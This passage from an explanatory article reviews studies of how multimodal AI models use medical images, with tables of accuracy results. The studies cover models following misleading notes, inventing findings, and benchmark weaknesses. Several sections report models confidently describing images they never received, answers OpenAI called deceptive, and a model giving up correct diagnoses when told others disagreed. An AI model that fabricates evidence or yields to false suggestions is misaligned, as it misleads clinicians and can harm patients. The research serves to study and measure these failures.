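| Zhou and colleagues | o4-mini-high | 92.5% | 94% | 91.5% |
| Zhou and colleagues | Claude 4 Opus | 89% | 92% | 54% |
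| Zhou and colleagues | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 90% | 91.5% | 65% |
| Restrepo and colleagues | GPT-5 | 83% | 83% | 67% |
| Restrepo and colleagues | Gemini 3 Pro | 83% | 83% | 68% |

Adding the image raised these models' accuracy by 0 to 15 percentage points. The largest gain, for GPT-4V Turbo, is somewhat inflated because the model often refused to answer short questions without a picture, and the researchers counted each refusal as wrong.

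A model can read images well and still gain little from them. OpenAI's o4-mini-high got 91.5% of the quiz right from the pictures alone, but adding them to the text gained it only 1.5 points because the text had already given it most of the answers. Claude 4 Opus had a similarly small gain of 3 points, but it got just 54% right from the pictures alone, so it seems to have depended much more on the text.

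Some models did worse with images. Qwen 3 scored 77% on the quiz with text alone and 69% with text and images, although a difference of that size could be due to chance. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4 Turbo also scored about two points lower on the Japanese examination with the images.

The Japanese results suggest that the benefit depends on the type of image. On the 79 questions with MRI scans, adding the images raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy from 49% to 67% and o4-mini's from 59% to 75%. On the 51 questions with nuclear medicine scans, which show where a radioactive tracer collects in the body, o3 fell from 76% to 73% and GPT-4.5 from 75% to 65%. These groups are small, and only 13 questions had X-rays. Over the whole examination, the gains for Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4.5 were statistically significant. With the images, o3 answered 12 more of the 233 questions correctly, which could be due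 to chance.

Agbareia and colleagues also tested three primary care physicians, whose accuracy rose from 42% to 71% when they saw the images. Their gain in percentage points was twice GPT-4o's, and the researchers concluded that the models benefit less from images than people do. But the physicians started with much lower accuracy and had more room to improve. The images eliminated 49% of the physicians' errors and 56% of GPT-4o's, so by that measure GPT-4o benefited at least as much.

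Images helped least in the longest cases. Buckley and colleagues gave GPT-4V and GPT-4V Turbo 69 published case records from Massachusetts General Hospital, and a physician judged the models' lists of possible diagnoses. Adding images either made no difference or made the results worse. The physician's quality ratings for GPT-4V Turbo also stayed the same when the researchers added tables and captions. Such records often describe the scan results in words, which may be why the images did not help. The same could be true of a hospital record that already contains the radiologist's report.

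### How much a history adds to an image

Adding a short history to an image usually helps more than adding an image to a long text. In *Visual Large Language Models in Radiology* (von der Stück, Vuskov and colleagues, 2026), radiologists in Aachen, Germany, asked seven models for the most likely diagnosis in 180 images, divided equally among X-rays, CT scans and MRI scans. The models first received the image alone, then the image with the patient's age, sex and main complaint. They had no answer choices, which makes the task harder than a multiple-choice question.

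With the history, the seven models' average accuracy rose from 10.6% to 24.0%. Gemini 2.0, the best of them, went from 40 correct diagnoses to 65. LLaVA-Med, an open model trained on medical images, went from four to 34, so most of its correct diagnoses depended on having the history.

The history also turned some right answers into wrong ones. When given it, the models often justified a diagnosis by the patient's symptoms or age without mentioning any specific feature of the image. The researchers didn't test the models on the history alone, so nobody can tell how many of the extra correct answers came from interpreting the image better and how many from guessing a common cause of the complaint.

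A doctor can't assume from a coherent explanation that the model found its evidence in the image. Gemini 2.0 described image findings that fitted its diagnosis in 172 of 180 cases, though the diagnosis was right far less often. The reviewers counted a description as fitting even if the finding wasn't in the image.

Other studies report that adding a history helps. In *A Comparative Assessment of ChatGPT, Gemini, and DeepSeek Accuracy*, a brief history improved all three models' diagnoses on 138 internal medicine images and narrowed the gaps between the models. *Large language models for ophthalmic examination understanding*, a 2026 review, describes several studies of eye disease in which models were much more accurate with full clinical information than with images alone.

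The Aachen researchers used models from late 2024 and early 2025, and newer models can do much better on some images without a history. Lu, Cheng and Gopalan (2026), in *Performance of multimodal large language models on image‐based surgical anatomy*, removed the context from 208 exam questions for medical students, and ChatGPT-5.1 answered 75.5% correctly from the images. Nearly half of the images were tissue slides, and teachers tend to choose images that show a condition clearly, so the score doesn't predict performance on ordinary hospital scans.

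### What happens when the text is wrong

Accurate text improves a model's score whether or not the model uses the image. Researchers therefore have to give the model text and images that conflict to see which it follows.

Buckley and colleagues took the 348 quiz cases that GPT-4V Turbo had answered correctly from the picture alone and added misleading text. When a fictional colleague suggested a wrong diagnosis, accuracy fell from 100% to 27%, and the model chose that diagnosis 68% of the time. Accuracy fell to 6.8% when the text was instead a made-up patient history that pointed to the wrong disease.

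One case was a chest X-ray of a 23-year-old man after a car accident. The correct answer was pneumothorax, air around the lung that can make it collapse. The model accepted each of the four wrong suggestions. When the colleague suggested a tear in the aorta, it described a widened space between the lungs. When the colleague suggested spinal fractures, it described irregular vertebrae in the same X-ray. But it rejected all four wrong suggestions about a photograph of a hairy, dark birthmark.

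Some of GPT-4V Turbo's drop in accuracy is probably not due to the text. The model answered 37% of the quiz correctly from the images alone, compared with the 20% expected from guessing. If it guessed evenly among the five options on every question it couldn't answer, about two in five of its correct answers were luck, and almost anything could have changed those. But if it had kept all its other correct answers, its accuracy on the questions it first got right would have stayed above 55%.

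*MC-CXR* (Lee, Kim and Choi, 2026) compared misleading context with accurate context of the same kind. Ten models were shown 240 chest X-rays from MIMIC-CXR, a large research collection, and asked to choose one of 12 answers for each. A radiologist picked a plausible false finding for each X-ray, then rewrote the reason for the examination, the previous report or a preliminary note to suggest it. Some versions instead used a misleading image, either another patient's X-ray presented as the patient's own earlier one or an arrow pointing to the wrong place.

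The table covers only films that a model had identified correctly without context, and each figure is an average over the ten models.

| Added context | Right answers lost, accurate context | Right answers lost, misleading context | Misled answers that named the false finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preliminary note | 13.3% | 78.1% | 85.3% |
| Previous report | 28.1% | 60.9% | 64.7% |
| Reason for examination | 31.3% | 45.6% | 64.2% |
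| Earlier X-ray | 29.2% | 35.7% | 18.0% |
| Arrow on the film | 42.4% | 61.7% | 16.5% |

The preliminary note had by far the strongest effect. Models also lost right answers when given a misleading reason for the examination, but they lost nearly a third even when the reason was genuine, so much of the loss reflects models changing their answers whenever something is added. Some genuine reasons may also have been unhelpful, because the researchers didn't check that each one pointed to the correct finding.

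Misleading text steered the models toward a particular error, while misleading images mostly led to other errors. About three-quarters of the wrong answers after misleading text named the false finding, compared with fewer than one in five after misleading images. This may be partly because the models couldn't recognize the false finding in the extra X-ray, which came from another patient.

The newest commercial models in this test were no exception:

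| Model | Film alone | With accurate note | With misleading note |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 30.4% | 70.8% | 10.8% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 28.3% | 68.8% | 10.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 21.2% | 66.2% | 11.7% |

These percentages cover all 240 films. Guessing would score about 8%, so the models were poor at reading the films even before anyone tried to mislead them. The test may understate their ability, because the researchers set them to minimal reasoning and allowed only single-letter answers. The answer key is also imperfect. A second radiologist who checked 51 of the films fully agreed with the first one's finding on 43.

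When Restrepo and colleagues paired X-rays with text from patients who had the opposite result, GPT-5's accuracy fell from 83% to 18% and Gemini 3 Pro's from 83% to 17%. A model that ignored the X-ray would have scored 17%, since the text alone gave the right answer 83% of the time. When the researchers kept the text and swapped the X-ray instead, both models still gave the answer that matched the text 82% of the time. *On the Risk of Misleading Reports* (Restrepo, Ktena and colleagues, 2025) reports that six open models also depended heavily on text, for both retinal images and chest X-rays.

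These two sets of chest X-ray results both use films from MIMIC-CXR, so they are not fully independent. The models may also have trained on some of the films and reports, because the collection has been available to researchers since 2019.

There is less evidence on other parts of the body. *Discordance Between Textual Reasoning and Visual Interpretation in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models from November 2025 on low back pain. On three cases with only CT or MRI images, the models averaged 1.70 on a scale from 1 to 4. On two cases that also had a history and laboratory results, they averaged 3.35 on a scale from 1 to 5.

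In one of the two cases with both text and images, the patient had ankylosing spondylitis, an inflammatory disease of the spine, and the text included a positive result for HLA-B27, a genetic marker linked to it. Most models named the disease but missed or misdiagnosed secondary conditions visible only in the images. Zhang and colleagues call this "textual masking". Five cases are too few to estimate how often it happens, and the image-only cases involved different patients, so we can't tell from the scores how much the text helped.

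The same models gave patients a medical disclaimer in 83% of text-only answers but in 28% of answers about images, where the models were less reliable.

In some image-only cases, the models also seemed to use the labels that mark each level of the spine as clues. Legible text inside an image can even override what the image shows, as Akbasli, Ozturk and colleagues (2026) found in *OCR-mediated modality dominance in vision-language models*.

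### Whether the models trust the text too much

The models in these tests gave wrong answers because they followed the text, but the researchers had made sure that the text was wrong. In a hospital, a preliminary note is usually right. GPT-5.5's scores in *MC-CXR* allow a rough calculation of how reliable the notes would have to be. If a share *p* of them is accurate, its expected accuracy with notes is

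70.8*p* + 10.8(1 − *p*)

When *p* is above about 0.33, this is higher than the 30.4% GPT-5.5 gets from the film alone. The model would therefore do better with the notes than without them, even if most notes were misleading.

In the test by Restrepo and colleagues, GPT-5 was right 83% of the time from text alone (odds of about 5 to 1) and 67% of the time from the film alone (about 2 to 1). If the two answers disagree and their errors are independent, Bayes' rule gives odds of about 2.4 to 1 that the text answer is right, a probability of 71%. If the model has to choose one answer and only these averages are available, following the text every time is the most accurate policy.

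Some films are easier to read than others. A good reader would follow the film when it is clear and the text when it isn't, and so would do better with both than with either alone. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro scored no higher with both than with the text alone, which suggests that they didn't distinguish the films they could read well from those they couldn't. This result is better evidence that they weigh the two sources poorly than the drop in accuracy when the text was wrong.

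GPT-4V Turbo's results support the same conclusion. One sentence from a colleague made it abandon most of its correct answers, including many it could not have reached by luck. It is harder to say how much of the change was a mistake with the misleading histories, because a detailed history that strongly suggests another disease is evidence, and it would also make a careful doctor less sure of the image.

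A careful doctor would probably also suspect an error, such as a photograph attached to the wrong patient's file. Bayes' rule as set out above leaves out this possibility because it assumes that the text and the image belong to the same person. When the two conflict sharply, the most useful response may be to point out the conflict and ask about it. Buckley and colleagues report that the models rarely noticed the discrepancy. In *MC-CXR*, the models could not mention one because they could reply only with a letter.

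Text unrelated to the image should be easier for models to handle. A report on a knee X-ray is almost no evidence about whether a chest film is normal, so its likelihood ratio is close to 1 and it shouldn't change the answer. Restrepo and colleagues added up to five artificially generated reports of this kind to each case. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 86% to 84% and Gemini 3 Pro's from 86% to 85%. Accuracy fell much further for some open models, from 79% to 66% for LLaVA 1.5 and from 85% to 71% for the medical model MedGemma 1.5. A hospital that runs a small model on its own computers therefore has more reason to remove irrelevant reports from the input.

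Instructions can change how much weight a model gives to the text. Lee and colleagues tested this with GPT-5.5 on the 73 films it had identified correctly without context. Telling the model that the current image was the primary evidence made no clear difference. Telling it to prefer the image whenever the context disagreed reduced the share of answers that became wrong, from 77% to 41% with a misleading note and from 55% to 37% with a misleading previous report.

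The researchers didn't test the same instruction with accurate notes, where it could do harm. GPT-5.5 identified only 30% of all the films correctly on its own, so a model that always relied on its own reading would often reject a correct note. Before deciding whether to use such an instruction, a hospital would have to measure how often its notes are wrong and how well the model reads its films.

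## Invented findings and descriptions of missing images

A vision-language model can report a false finding even without misleading text. For example, it can report fluid around the lungs when neither the film nor the notes show any sign of it. It can also describe in detail an image it never received.

### Findings invented on chest films

In *HalluCXR*, Wang and Li (2026) tested six models for false findings on 856 chest radiographs from MIMIC-CXR, the collection also used in the tests of misleading notes. For each radiograph, they asked every model to describe all findings, answer a yes/no question about one finding, and give a differential diagnosis (a list of diseases that could explain the image). Software searched the 15,408 answers for 12 findings and compared the results with labels from the radiologists' reports.

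Between 61.9% and 82.3% of answers contained an error, depending on the model. Wang and Li call all of these errors hallucinations, but the errors include missed findings as well as invented ones. A normal film has no findings to miss, so the error rate on normal films better measures how often a model invents findings.

| Model | All answers with an error | Normal films | Full descriptions | Yes/no questions | Differential diagnoses |
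|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiomedCLIP | 61.9% | 7.6% | 79.1% | 27.6% | 79.1% |
| LLaVA-NeXT | 67.1% | 69.3% | 81.7% | 20.9% | 98.8% |
| GPT-5.1 | 71.1% | 54.0% | 86.9% | 29.8% | 96.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 71.2% | 89.1% | 95.7% | 20.8% | 97.2% |
| InternVL2 | 76.6% | 70.8% | 97.2% | 33.9% | 98.6% |
| Qwen2-VL | 82.3% | 43.4% | 83.2% | 65.0% | 98.8% |

BiomedCLIP did best on normal films, but it doesn't write free text. It only matches a film against a fixed list of findings.

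The rates depend heavily on what the model is asked to do. Asking for a differential diagnosis on a normal film encourages a model to name diseases, and the software may have counted them as invented findings.

Wang and Li recommend yes/no questions as an easy first defense, but the low error rate on these questions is partly due to the mix of answers. The right answer was "yes" to 79% of them, so a program that always said yes would have been wrong only 21% of the time. LLaVA-NeXT and Gemini 3 Flash came close to doing that, with balanced accuracies of 50.0% and 52.7%, about what guessing would score. On normal films, where the right answer was "no", Gemini 3 Flash must have been wrong on at least two-thirds of the yes/no questions, because its average error rate on those films over the three requests was 89.1%. GPT-5.1 made more errors on yes/no questions overall but had a balanced accuracy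 of 74.2%.

The models most often invented common findings, such as hazy areas in the lungs, pleural effusions and enlarged hearts. They most often missed rare ones, including 75% of fractures and 71% of cases of pneumothorax. This pattern fits a language prior, since a model trained on many radiology reports would predict an effusion more often than a fracture.

Wang and Li also report that about 52% of the errors on normal films were severe, compared with 27% to 44% on abnormal ones. Severe errors were those that could lead to the wrong treatment or a missed disease. For example, a doctor who believed in an invented pneumothorax might put a tube into a healthy chest. However, Gemini 3 Flash was the only model whose answers contained severe errors most often on normal films.

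The severity ratings are also doubtful. For five of the six models, another language model assigned them, and it over-reported errors. In a sample the researchers checked by hand, it flagged 34 of the 38 answers in which they found no error.

### Answer length and voting as safeguards

Answers with errors averaged 1,297 characters and clean ones 402, so Wang and Li suggest using length as a warning sign. A randomly chosen faulty answer is longer than a randomly chosen clean one about 78% of the time. Much of this difference comes from the type of request, because yes/no questions get short answers. When answers to the same type of request are compared, the faulty one is longer 45% of the time for yes/no questions (slightly below chance), 65% for full descriptions and 79% for differential diagnoses.

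A longer answer also has more room for false statements. Full descriptions from the five models that write text averaged between 1,229 and 2,084 characters, so the proposed threshold of 745 characters would flag most of them. A clinic that wants such descriptions would have to review nearly all of them.

A model's stated confidence was also a poor guide to its accuracy. Qwen2-VL gave 89% of its answers a confidence of 100%, and nearly three-quarters of those answers contained an error.

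Wang and Li then combined the six models into an ensemble, which reports a finding only if enough models agree. Two versions weighted each model's vote, either by how well its confidence matched its accuracy or by its record with that finding.

| Rule for reporting a finding | Absent findings reported | Real findings missed | Reported findings that were real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any one model | 32.9% | 12.4% | 29.3% |
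| At least three models | 5.4% | 53.0% | 57.6% |
| At least four models | 0.8% | 72.7% | 84.6% |
| Votes weighted by confidence match | 9.9% | 35.8% | 50.1% |
| Votes weighted by record on the finding | 5.0% | 51.9% | 59.9% |

The last rule cut invented findings by 84.8%, but four in ten reported findings were still false, and the share of real findings missed rose from about one in eight to more than half. The reduction is measured against a rule that accepts every false alarm from any of the six models, so a clinic that now uses one model would probably see a smaller improvement.

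### Invention across five types of image

*Benchmarking VLM Medical Hallucination Across 5 Modalities* (Cao and Peng, November 2026) describes a benchmark of 1,000 questions about CT scans, MRI scans, chest X-rays, ECGs and tissue slides. A quarter are ordinary questions about the image. Another quarter are paired with the wrong type of image, such as a CT scan with a question about an ECG. The other half contain a false claim, either as a hidden assumption or as an open suggestion.

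| Question | Average of ten models | GPT-4o | Qwen3-VL 8B | MedGemma 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 51.3% | 64.0% | 62.8% | 51.2% |
| Wrong type of image | 64.8% | 99.2% | 98.8% | 86.0% |
| Hidden false assumption | 45.9% | 83.2% | 92.0% | 70.0% |
| Open false suggestion | 15.8% | 34.4% | 38.0% | 21.2% |

The better models almost always noticed when an image was the wrong type. They did much worse when the question explicitly suggested something false. Earlier tests found a similar effect from a colleague's wrong diagnosis.

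Average accuracy ranged from 40.4% on tissue slides to 48.3% on MRI scans. The 42.6% for ECGs is probably inflated, because only 31 of the ECG questions contained an open false suggestion, compared with 60 of the CT questions.

Medical training did not prevent errors. The 4-billion-parameter version of MedGemma got 27.0% of all questions right, while a general Qwen model of the same size got 64.2%. The only commercial model tested was GPT-4o, from 2024, so these results provide little evidence about current commercial models.

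### Descriptions of images that were never sent

In *Mirage* (March 2026), Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues at Stanford gave the name "mirage" to a model's confident description of an image it never received. (The medical retrieval benchmark MIRAGE is unrelated.) The group distinguishes mirages from ordinary hallucinations, in which a model adds a false detail to a real image. A mirage can lead to a correct answer, but the model has still made up the evidence for it.

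The researchers built a test, Phantom-0, from 200 questions that refer to an image, ten in each of 20 categories. One question was what type of fracture is visible in "this chest X-ray". They sent each question as text alone, with no hint that anything was missing. GPT-5 then judged whether the answer mentioned the missing image or expressed any uncertainty. An answer that did neither counted as a mirage.

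All the models tested, including versions of GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, produced mirages more than 60% of the time on average. A University of Virginia lesson plan on the study lists rates of 81% for GPT-5.1, 86% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 90.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Some of the answers looked like professional reports. GPT-5 described a normal chest X-ray under the usual headings of "Findings" and "Impression". Gemini 3 Pro reported a stroke in the left side of the brain. When asked to identify the tissue on a slide, GPT-5 answered kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered heart muscle, and each gave microscopic details that fit its answer. The models also transcribed handwritten notes that didn't exist, so if a fax is missing, invented text could end up in a record.

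Telling the models to base their statements on the visual evidence, an instruction meant to improve accuracy, made the problem worse, and most produced mirages 90% to 100% of the time. The companies' chat apps noticed missing images more often than the programming interfaces that hospitals and software firms use. But adding "Number of attachments: 1" to the message raised the apps' mirage rate to a similar level.

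Asadi and colleagues also asked Gemini 3 Pro to describe and diagnose five kinds of missing medical image, 200 times each. "Normal" was among the common answers, but diseases together were more common. Many were urgent, including melanoma and STEMI, a type of heart attack that needs immediate treatment. This skew comes from only one model, and the researchers told it an image was attached and asked for a "final diagnosis", which may have suggested disease. An invented image can also be falsely reassuring, as with GPT-5's normal chest report.

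### From a failed upload to a diagnosis

Suppose the doctor of the woman with heart failure wants to know whether her potassium of 5.9 has affected her heart. The clinic's software prepares a message with the typed case, the question and a line saying that one image is attached. The connection then fails during the upload of her ECG photo, and only the text gets through.

The model has to continue a text about an ECG from a patient with high potassium. In its training data, such a text would usually go on to describe the tracing, and the best-known sign of high potassium is tall, pointed T waves. The model therefore reports these in several leads and advises emergency treatment, but the patient's ECG is normal.

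The answer is close to what the doctor expected and names the leads, so she has no reason to ask whether the photo arrived. If the summary had left out the potassium, the model might have described a normal tracing, and she could have sent the patient home without anyone having read the ECG.

Images can also go missing without any technical fault. Some of the products described earlier drop pictures from long PDFs or Word files, so a user could ask about a picture the model never received.

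### Tests of newer models

In *Hearsay*, Vohra (2026) gave three newer models nearly the same request, with one added sentence about the patient's age, sex and race. None of the requests included an image. The table shows the most common diagnosis and how often it appeared in 100 attempts.

| Claimed image and patient | Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-ray, no description | none | pneumonia, 7 | normal, 6 |
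| Chest X-ray, Black man aged 32 | sarcoidosis, 43 | sarcoidosis, 77 | none |
| Brain MRI, white woman aged 32 | none | multiple sclerosis, 72 | multiple sclerosis, 1 |
| Skin mole, white man aged 65 | melanoma, 94 | melanoma, 40 | none |

GPT-5.4 invented diagnoses for every type of patient. Claude Opus 4.7 usually refused, with a few striking exceptions, and Gemini 3.1 Pro refused almost always. Gemini 3.1 Pro seems to have improved on Gemini 3 Pro, but Vohra's request required the models to fill in a field stating whether an image was present, which may have prompted them to check.

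The diagnoses partly follow real differences in risk. Sarcoidosis, an inflammatory disease that often affects the lungs, is more common in Black Americans, and melanoma is more common in older white men. Vohra couldn't tell whether the models had learned accurate disease rates or a bias. But accurate rates alone wouldn't explain 94 melanoma diagnoses in 100 attempts, because most moles are harmless even in older white men.

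GPT-5.4 invented a diagnosis for 11% of the missing chest X-rays when given no patient description, and for 34% to 64% when given one, depending on the stated race. Real clinical requests nearly always include such details, so a test that leaves them out may make a model look safer than it would be in a clinic.

In 62 of Claude's 94 melanoma answers, the written explanation stated that there was no image, but the separate diagnosis field still listed melanoma. The explanation would have warned a doctor who read it, but hospital software that copied only the diagnosis field would have put melanoma in the record.

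Small changes in wording also mattered. When Vohra replaced "skin mole" with "skin lesion", Claude refused all 100 times, while GPT-5.4 kept naming the same disease about as often. A hospital that tested only "skin lesion" would have missed Claude's problem.

OpenAI had already tried to train this behavior out of its models. While training GPT-5, it removed images and other content from requests and rewarded the model for admitting that it couldn't do the task. On questions about charts with the images removed, GPT-5's reasoning version gave deceptive answers 9% of the time, compared with 87% for the earlier o3. The 9% rate is far below the rate of over 60% on Phantom-0, but the two tests used different questions and definitions of a bad answer.

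OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that GPT-5.2 was more likely than earlier models to invent answers about missing images, partly because some prompts required a strict format, such as a single whole number. An answer in that format can't mention that the image is missing. Medical software often requires strict formats because they are easy to store.

Blank or unrelated images cause similar errors. In *Detect Before You Leap*, Miah, Haque and colleagues (2026) tested 14 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.8, on about 19,000 pairs of questions and images. Only a quarter of the pairs had the right image, and the rest had a blank or unrelated one. The models answered between 76% and 100% of the questions in those mismatched pairs. The published mirage rates are lower, at 57.3% to 75.0%, because they are calculated over all pairs, which makes 75% the highest possible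 rate.

Models sometimes answer a question about an image even after noticing that the image is blank. *Conviction Without Evidence* (2026) tested this on 60 questions from an Italian state medical examination. The model pointed out the blank image on 35 questions but declined to answer only four to six. When told that others agreed on a different answer, it gave up 94% of its diagnoses with the real image and 98% with the blank one, so a doctor couldn't tell whether it had used an image from how firmly it held to a diagnosis.

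Further training can reduce the problem. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) describes a method that lowered mirage rates on invalid images from 45–88% to 3–18% across ten base models. It eliminated mirages on blank images. The remaining mirages occurred with wrong images from the same field, such as another patient's scan. The trained models also refused some valid images. None of these tests covers GPT-6 or Gemini 4.

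### Benchmark scores without the images

If a model can answer a question about a missing image, a right answer doesn't prove that it used the image when it had one. *Mirage Probes* (2026) points out that nobody can detect this from a single answer, so researchers compare answers with and without the image. For whole benchmarks, Asadi and colleagues define

mirage score = accuracy without images ÷ accuracy with images × 100%

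GPT-5.1, for example, correctly answered 456 of the 1,042 questions (43.8%) in MicroVQA, a benchmark about microscope images, without seeing the images. With the images it scored 61.5%, so its mirage score, the ratio of the two, is 71%. Across four models and six benchmarks, each model's average mirage score was between 70% and 80%. Averages for individual benchmarks ranged from 60% to 99%, and the medical benchmarks were toward the top of that range.

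The mirage score does not correct for guessing. In this test, VQA-RAD, one of the medical benchmarks, consists of yes/no questions, so random guessing would get half of them right. A model that scored 80% with the images and guessed at random without them would have a mirage score of 62.5%, even though all of its accuracy above chance came from the images.

A high mirage score can also mean that a model is good at using the text. *PathoJev* (2026) reports results for two models that read tissue slides. On the PathVQA benchmark, both got about 95% right with the images. Without the images, the smaller model got 62.1% right and the larger one 86.2%, which gives mirage scores of 66% and 91%. The larger model may use the slides just as well and guess better when it has none.

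Asadi and colleagues report that in every pairing of model and benchmark, accuracy without images exceeded the gain from adding them. By their own counts, Gemini 3 Pro on MicroVQA is an exception. It answered 32.1% of questions correctly without images and 68.8% with them, a gain of 36.7 points.

The researchers removed the images from 100,000 public practice questions in ReXVQA, a large benchmark of multiple-choice questions about chest X-rays, and trained a small text-only language model on them. On a separate, unpublished set of questions, the model beat every leading vision-language model and outscored radiologists by more than 10% on average. It also wrote explanations describing what the X-rays supposedly showed.

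The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *The mirage of visual understanding in current frontier models*, concluded that something was "deeply wrong". The result is certainly damning for the benchmark, because its questions must contain patterns that give away many answers. It is weaker evidence about the other models, which may not have learned those patterns, and no evidence about how well radiologists read films, since they had not practiced on 100,000 questions from the same source.

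Researchers often look for such giveaways with a text-only control, giving a model the question without the image. Many researchers tell the model that the image is missing and ask it to guess. When Asadi and colleagues did this with GPT-5.1, its accuracy fell on all three benchmarks they tried. On MMMU-Pro, a set of college-level questions, it did better in 23 of 30 subjects when the prompt didn't mention the missing image.

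They suspect that a model that assumes an image is there picks up patterns that it doesn't use when guessing openly. The extra instruction could also have made GPT-5.1, the only model tested this way, more cautious. In either case, a control that tells the model that the image is missing can underestimate how much the text reveals about the answer.

### What the B-Clean filter removes

Asadi and colleagues propose a filter, B-Clean, to make existing benchmarks depend more on the images. Each model first answers every question without the image. The filter removes any question that at least one model gets right, and the models then answer the remaining questions with the images.

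On MicroVQA, the filter removed 802 of the 1,042 questions and left 240. The last column of the table follows from the published percentages.

| Model | Right without images, all 1,042 | Accuracy with images, all 1,042 | Accuracy with images, remaining 240 | Right with images, removed 802 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 456 | 61.5% | 15.4% | about 604 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 468 | 63.5% | 22.1% | about 609 |
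| Gemini 3 Pro | 335 | 68.8% | 23.2% | about 661 |

MicroVQA questions have up to five options, so random guessing should get at least 20% right. GPT-5.1 scored 15.4%, which suggests that the filter itself lowered the result, so the score is probably not a good measure of how many of the images the model can read.

One reason is that the filter can't distinguish questions whose wording reveals the answer from questions that a model guessed correctly. Suppose the wording reveals nothing and three models guess at random among five options. The chance that all three are wrong is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 51%, so the filter would remove nearly half of the questions even though their wording was sound.

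Removing the questions a model answers correctly without images lowers its score if it tends to repeat its guesses. For example, a model might be able to read the images for 500 of 1,000 questions. It guesses the other 500 answers from the wording and gets 100 right by luck, so it scores 60%. Without any images, it guesses all 1,000 answers from the wording and gets about 200 right, including the same 100. Removing those 200 questions leaves 800. The model can read the images for 400 of them and repeats its wrong guesses on the other 400, so its score falls to 50%. A model that couldn't read any of the images would fall from 20% to zero.

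The remaining questions are also unusually hard. All three models answered them incorrectly from the text alone, so the wording of many probably suggests a wrong answer. A model that sensibly combines text and image will do worse on such questions, much as it does when a researcher plants a misleading note. Questions with a mistake in the answer key are also likely to remain after filtering, because a model that answers them correctly is marked wrong.

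Scores fell less on the other two benchmarks. GPT-5.1's score fell from 65.5% to 41.1% on MedXpertQA, a set of difficult medical questions, and from 76.0% to 67.1% on MMMU-Pro. Gemini 2.5 Pro's score on MMMU-Pro hardly changed. The models' ranking changed on two of the three benchmarks, so a hospital could choose a different model after filtering.

Asadi and colleagues warn that the filtered scores are useful only for comparing the models used in the filtering, and that some questions answerable without images may remain. They haven't identified the mechanism behind mirages, and they don't claim that models never use images. Results on the 802 removed MicroVQA questions show that models do use them, since Gemini 3 Pro got 335 right without the images and about 661 with them.

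## Changing the image to test whether the answer depends on it

To test whether a model uses an image, researchers can keep the question the same, change the image and see whether the answer changes. They can remove the image, replace it with something meaningless, hide the part that shows the finding, or swap in another patient's image. Accuracy alone doesn't show whether the model used the image, because a model can answer correctly without it, or use it and still answer incorrectly.

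*Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* (Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues, 2026) tested eight systems on 2,548 yes/no questions about MIMIC-CXR films. Most questions asked whether the film showed a particular finding, and the rest asked whether a sentence from a report described the film. One system, a text-only version of MedGemma, received the questions without the films. It still answered 55.3% correctly, a higher score than two of the models that had the films. On 452 questions where the finding was always present, and always answering yes would have scored 100%, it scored 91.8% because it answered yes to nearly every question.

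Accuracy can also mislead a hospital choosing between models. Qwen3-VL 32B scored 65.0% overall and MedGemma 1.5 4B scored 58.2%. But on the 1,852 questions about findings, MedGemma answered 1,249 correctly and Qwen 1,150. Qwen's lead came from the 696 questions about report sentences, where the right answer was usually no because 576 of the sentences contained a planted error. Qwen's balanced accuracy on these questions, which corrects for that imbalance, was not significantly better than the text-only model's.

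### Removing the image

In 2025, a team at Microsoft stress-tested GPT-5 and several other models. Removing the images lowered GPT-5's accuracy from 86.6% to 82.9% on 1,141 questions from the medical journal *JAMA*, and from 80.9% to 67.6% on 743 questions from the *New England Journal of Medicine* quiz. Clinicians who rated the benchmarks judged most of the *JAMA* questions solvable from the text alone, which would explain the smaller drop.

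The team then selected 175 quiz questions that should be impossible to answer without the image. Guessing would give a score of 20%. In another test, the team replaced all four wrong options with other plausible ones.

| Model | With image | Text only | Text only, new wrong options | With image, new wrong options |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 66.3% | 37.7% | 20.0% | 90.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 67.4% | 37.1% | 17.1% | 92.6% |
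| o3 | 61.7% | 37.7% | 20.0% | 89.1% |
| o4-mini | 58.9% | 33.7% | 17.1% | 85.1% |
| GPT-4o | 46.3% | 3.4% | 2.3% | 84.0% |

Without the image, GPT-5 scored well above chance on the original options but fell to chance when the wrong options changed. If it had remembered the answer or worked it out from the wording of the question, new wrong options should have made little difference. The original options therefore probably contained a clue to the right answer, perhaps because it stood out among them.

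With the picture included, replacing the wrong options raised GPT-5's score to 90.9%. The quiz's original wrong options may include diseases that look like the one in the picture, while the replacements may be easier to rule out by eye. If so, GPT-5 could use the pictures to reject diagnoses that didn't fit them, even though it often failed to tell similar-looking diseases apart.

GPT-4o scored 3.4%, far below chance, because it often refused to answer without an image. Refusing is the right response, but it also gives GPT-4o the largest drop in accuracy in the table. A large drop can therefore mean that a model depends on images or that it refuses when they are missing, and researchers have to count refusals separately to tell which.

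By the time *Nature Medicine* published the study in June 2026, newer models had replaced GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The percentages are therefore a poor guide to how GPT-6 or Gemini 4 would perform. But the questions still have the same weakness, and a better language model might exploit it more. Newer models have also done badly in related tests. In one, GPT-5.5 usually followed misleading notes.

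### Replacing the image

Replacing an image with a blank or meaningless one tests whether a model relies on it, without leaving an obvious gap in the input. Lotfinia and colleagues replaced every film with the same random noise, then with the same photograph of a cat. Three vision-language models that normally used the films answered "no" whenever they gave an answer. One of them, Gemma 4 26B, declined to answer 1,599 of the 1,852 questions about the cat photograph, usually explaining that there was no chest.

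Answering no is reasonable when a picture shows no sign of disease, but it makes the change in accuracy hard to interpret. A model that answers no to every question scores zero if every film in the test shows the finding and 100% if none does. The same model could therefore seem to depend entirely on the image in one test and not at all in another.

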